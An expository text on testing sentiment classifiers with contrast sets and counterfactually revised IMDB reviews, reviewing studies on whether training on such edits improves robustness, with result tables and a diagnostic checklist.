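The revised reviews also seem easier to learn, probably because many workers used the same few words of praise and blame. An SVM trained on 1,707 revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews, while one trained on the same number of originals scored 80.0% on other originals.

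The first SVM scored only 58.3% on originals, partly because revising a review reverses the sentiment associated with its spurious cues. If most horror films get bad reviews, most revised reviews of horror films are positive, and a classifier trained only on revisions will treat "horror" as praise. The difference between 91.2% and 58.3% therefore reflects these reversed cues as well as the traces.

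A trace matters only if it affects the sentiment classifier, and the 77.3% doesn't show that it does. As with machine-written edits, this can be settled with a control in which the same editors change about as many words in each review but keep its verdict. Suppose a classifier scores 94% on the originals, 92% on these control edits and 86% on the reversed reviews. Then editing alone could account for about two points of the eight-point drop, and the other six come from the reversal.

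Automatic edits probably need this control more than human ones. Gupta and colleagues trained BERT to detect TextFooler's edits to news items, then tested it on all five attacks. It detected over 75% of the edits from every attack except BAE, while flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary news items. A sentiment classifier could fail on such text because the wording is odd.

Even a failure that remains after all these checks shows only that the classifier is wrong about this edit, not why. If the editor changed "superb" to "dreadful", added "never" and lowered the rating, the tester has to make these changes separately to find out which ones the classifier misses. Some of the partly edited reviews won't have a clear label, but their predicted probabilities still show how much each change affected the prediction.

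### What a pass shows

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a classifier departs from the correct boundary, but it can't confirm that the classifier follows that boundary. They add that ordinary test sets, adversarial examples and other perturbations have the same limitation.

A classifier can score well on a test of edited reviews even if it departs from the correct boundary near every review. Suppose each review has ten equally likely edits that would reverse its verdict, and the classifier always fails on exactly one of them. If the test includes one randomly chosen edit per review, the classifier gets 90% of the edits right. With two edits per review, it gets both right for 80% of the reviews, and with five it gets all of them right for only half.

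Each published IMDB set has one edit per original, so it is the most lenient version of this test. Since crowd workers and experts edited the same 488 test reviews, a tester can combine the two sets, without writing new edits, and count a review as passed only if the classifier is right on the original and both edits.

The scores are too imprecise to show that the best fine-tuned classifier is better than people at labelling the expert edits. The classifier got 95.7% right, and members of Gardner's team got 93.9%. But the team members may have labelled as few as 100 edits, in which case their score has a 95% interval of about 87% to 97%, which includes the classifier's score.

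It is also unclear what the last few points of accuracy measure. The best classifier was wrong on about 21 of the 488 edits. If most readers would dispute the labels of 20 edits, an excellent classifier should be "wrong" on about that many. Another classifier could reach the same score by matching some of the disputed labels and misclassifying some clear reviews. The score is the same in both cases, but a reader could tell them apart by checking the 21 errors and a similar number of unclear edits that the classifier got "right".

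At this level, an extra point is not very informative. New edits that focus on sarcasm, other people's opinions and the clauses that decide a review's sentiment would be more informative, as long as human readers still agree on the labels.

Results on another task show that a model can score high on average and still fail at some abilities. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their 19 models to decide whether two questions ask the same thing, and all of them were over 89% accurate on the ordinary test set. But on 53 simple tests in the style of CheckList, every model reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the tests. No model got above 60% on seven of them, a weakness that would have gone unnoticed if those seven tests had been left out.

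A score of 95% on the IMDB pairs shows that a classifier handles the kinds of edit in the set, in about the proportions the editors wrote them. If most of the edits replace opinion words, the score mainly measures how well the classifier handles changes to those words.

### Training on edited reviews

A tester may also want to know whether a classifier that does well on edited reviews will do well on reviews from another website. Much of the evidence comes from studies that added edited texts to the training data and then tested the classifier on texts from other sources.

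Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on 1,707 original reviews and their revisions. They also trained the same classifiers on about 3,400 originals, so that the number of reviews couldn't explain any gain. They tested both versions on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews, and tweets. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when revisions replaced half of the originals.

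| Classifier | Revised IMDB | Original IMDB | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | +43.0 | +3.7 | +15.7 | +9.3 | +12.1 |
| SVM | +33.0 | −1.4 | +2.4 | +5.3 | +5.8 |
| LSTM | +32.4 | +1.1 | +16.8 | +13.4 | +8.2 |
| LSTM with ELMo | +30.9 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +0.5 | +5.2 |
| BERT | +9.0 | −1.7 | +5.1 | +3.6 | +4.1 |

Accuracy on the other collections rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, the exception being the ELMo model on Amazon reviews. A plausible reason is that editors who reverse the sentiment of a horror film review leave the word "horror" alone, so it appears once with each label and no longer predicts either. Consistent with this explanation, genre words and the other irrelevant words on the list lost their influence in the SVM.

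The gain on revised reviews poorly predicts the gain on other data. After the new training, the SVM, the LSTM and the ELMo model all improved by 31 to 33 points on the revised IMDB reviews. On Amazon reviews, the SVM gained 2.4 points, the LSTM gained 16.8 and the ELMo model lost 0.7.

Much of the gain on the revisions probably comes from learning how these particular workers edit. Similarly, Gardner and colleagues chose not to provide edits for training because a classifier could learn another set of simple rules from them. When a classifier has been trained on crowd revisions, its score on more revisions from the same workers is an ordinary test score. The expert edits, or edits from a new team, would be a better test of robustness.

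Kaushik and colleagues considered whether a classifier trained on both kinds of review might learn to detect revisions, guess the original label from the unchanged text, and output the opposite. BERT detected revisions with 77.3% accuracy, and the best classifier trained on the unchanged text alone predicted the original label with 60.2% accuracy. If errors in the two steps are independent, these figures suggest that the strategy would be right only about 56% of the time (0.773 × 0.602 + 0.227 × 0.398). BERT scored 95.1% on the revisions after combined training, so it must have learned much more than this strategy.

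Comparing equal numbers of reviews is fair in an experiment, but someone training an IMDB classifier gets labels for original reviews free from the star ratings and has to pay for revisions. Adding the 1,707 revisions to 19,000 originals raised BERT's accuracy on revisions from 88.3% to 93.9% and left its accuracy on originals unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues didn't test the classifiers trained on these larger sets on the other three collections, so their results don't show whether revisions still help there when a classifier has already trained on plenty of originals.

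Later results suggest there may be little left to gain for product and business reviews. For each new collection, Gupta and colleagues list the model whose accuracy held up best after the move from IMDB. RoBERTa-Large scored 94.9% on Amazon reviews from the same six product categories that Kaushik and colleagues had used, and OPT-125M, a small model, scored 91.0% on Yelp. BERT with combined training had scored 85.1% on Amazon and 89.4% on Yelp. The newer classifiers were trained only on original reviews, but on many more of them, and RoBERTa-Large is also a stronger model than BERT.

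Tweets are harder to classify. OPT-125M again held up best, but its accuracy fell from 89.1% on IMDB to 81.3% on tweets. Mistral 7B fell from 95.1% to 70.6%, although it did slightly better on Amazon and Yelp than on IMDB. So even for a model that does well on the IMDB contrast pairs, success on one new website doesn't guarantee success on another.

### Evidence against training on edits

Two studies found much less benefit, but neither tested sentiment. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa for natural language inference on 8,300 sentence pairs, made up of 1,700 originals and the edits Kaushik and colleagues had collected for them. For comparison, they trained it on 8,300 unedited pairs and on the 1,700 originals alone.

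They tested all three versions on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten other sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but training on 8,300 unedited pairs worked just as well. One special test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The version trained with edits did worse on this test than either of the others, perhaps because the editors had often used negation to create a contradiction.

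Huang and colleagues link the result to the small size of the edits. An edited example repeats most of its original, so it adds few new words and phrases. The edited training set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an unedited set of the same size. The researchers still recommend edited examples for testing, where the repetition helps isolate the change that matters.

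Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how narrow edits can do harm, using a linear model. The label *y* is +1 or −1. Each text has some real evidence *x_r*, whose average is *yμ_r*, and some spurious features *x_s*, whose average is *yμ_s*. Without edits, the model can't tell the two apart and gives weight to both. An ideal edit moves all the real evidence to the average for the opposite label and leaves *x_s* alone. The spurious features then appear equally often with both labels, and the best-fitting weights are

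*w = [Σ_r⁻¹ μ_r, 0]*

where *Σ_r* describes how the pieces of real evidence vary together. The zero means that the model ignores the spurious features completely.

Now suppose the editors change only part of the real evidence, *x_r1*, and never touch the rest, *x_r2*. The untouched part also appears equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it just as it ignores the spurious features. Joshi and He prove that this can be worse than not training on edits at all. If every feature has the same variance and the real and spurious evidence are equally strong, it is worse whenever

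*‖μ_r1‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77*

where the same quantity for all the real evidence is 1. Roughly speaking, the edits have to cover more than three quarters of the real evidence to be sure of avoiding harm in this model.

In film reviews, editors may neglect the structure of an argument. If they always replace "superb" with "dreadful" and never change which clause decides the verdict, a classifier won't learn from these pairs how "but" affects the verdict. A neural network also trained on ordinary reviews won't completely lose the ability to interpret "but", so the threshold itself shouldn't be applied to real classifiers.

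Joshi and He did find the predicted pattern in natural language inference. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 unedited examples. Some of the accuracies were:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
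| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit helped with that type and hurt with the others. Mixing more types while keeping the total at 1,400 examples raised accuracy on MNLI. But on BoolQ, training only on replaced words beat training on unedited examples for all five types of edit tested.

The findings on sentiment may look better because Kaushik and colleagues' study used small training sets and older models, the conditions where edits should help most. In natural language inference, edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With more than that, unedited data did better. The effect also depended on the model. Edits raised BERT's score on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered the stronger RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

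Defenders of edited training data can answer part of this. According to Joshi and He, Kaushik and three co-authors analysed a similar linear model in 2021 and showed that training on edits can help. They also found that adding noise to the passages people had edited hurt classifiers more than adding it to other passages, so people pick out real evidence when they edit. Joshi and He accept this and object only that editors pick out too little of it.

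The two positions are fairly compatible. Sufficiently varied edits should help a classifier ignore spurious cues, and the crowd revisions of IMDB reviews were apparently varied enough to help small and older classifiers on text from other websites. It is doubtful that they would help a strong current model. A gain on edits after this kind of training shouldn't count as a gain in general robustness until it also appears on other types of edits and on unedited reviews from elsewhere.

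### From a pattern to the next check

A pattern in the scores usually has several possible causes, and the next check should distinguish between them. The following table applies when the differences in scores are too large to be due to chance.

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much lower accuracy on edits than on originals | Reliance on text that editors left alone; unclear edits; traces of editing; originals in the training data | Have new readers judge failed and passed edits together; run control edits that keep the verdict; look for the originals in the training data |
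| Higher accuracy on edits than on originals | Training on edits by the same people; plainer opinion words in the edits; wrong labels on the originals | Test on another team's edits; recheck the originals' labels |
| Passes invariance tests but fails contrast pairs | Too little response to changes in meaning; edits beyond the length limit | Compare the shortened inputs; see whether the probabilities move in the right direction |
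| Passes contrast pairs but fails invariance tests | Too much response to any change; label-preserving edits that changed the verdict; memorised pairs | Compare with a trivial control edit; recheck the failed edits; write new pairs |
| Most failures involve one phenomenon | A real weakness; a phenomenon on which readers also disagree | Write more edits of that kind and report readers' agreement on them |
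| Scores at or near the human level | A set that is too easy; memorised pairs; real skill with these kinds of edit | Read the remaining errors; require two edits per review; write new edits of harder kinds |
| Good scores on edits but poor accuracy on another website | Edits that cover few kinds of evidence; different vocabulary or text length; a different meaning for the labels | Label a sample from the new website by hand, then edit some of those texts |
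| Large gain on edits after training on edits, with little gain elsewhere | Learning the editors' habits; too few kinds of edit in training | Leave one kind of edit out of training and test on it |
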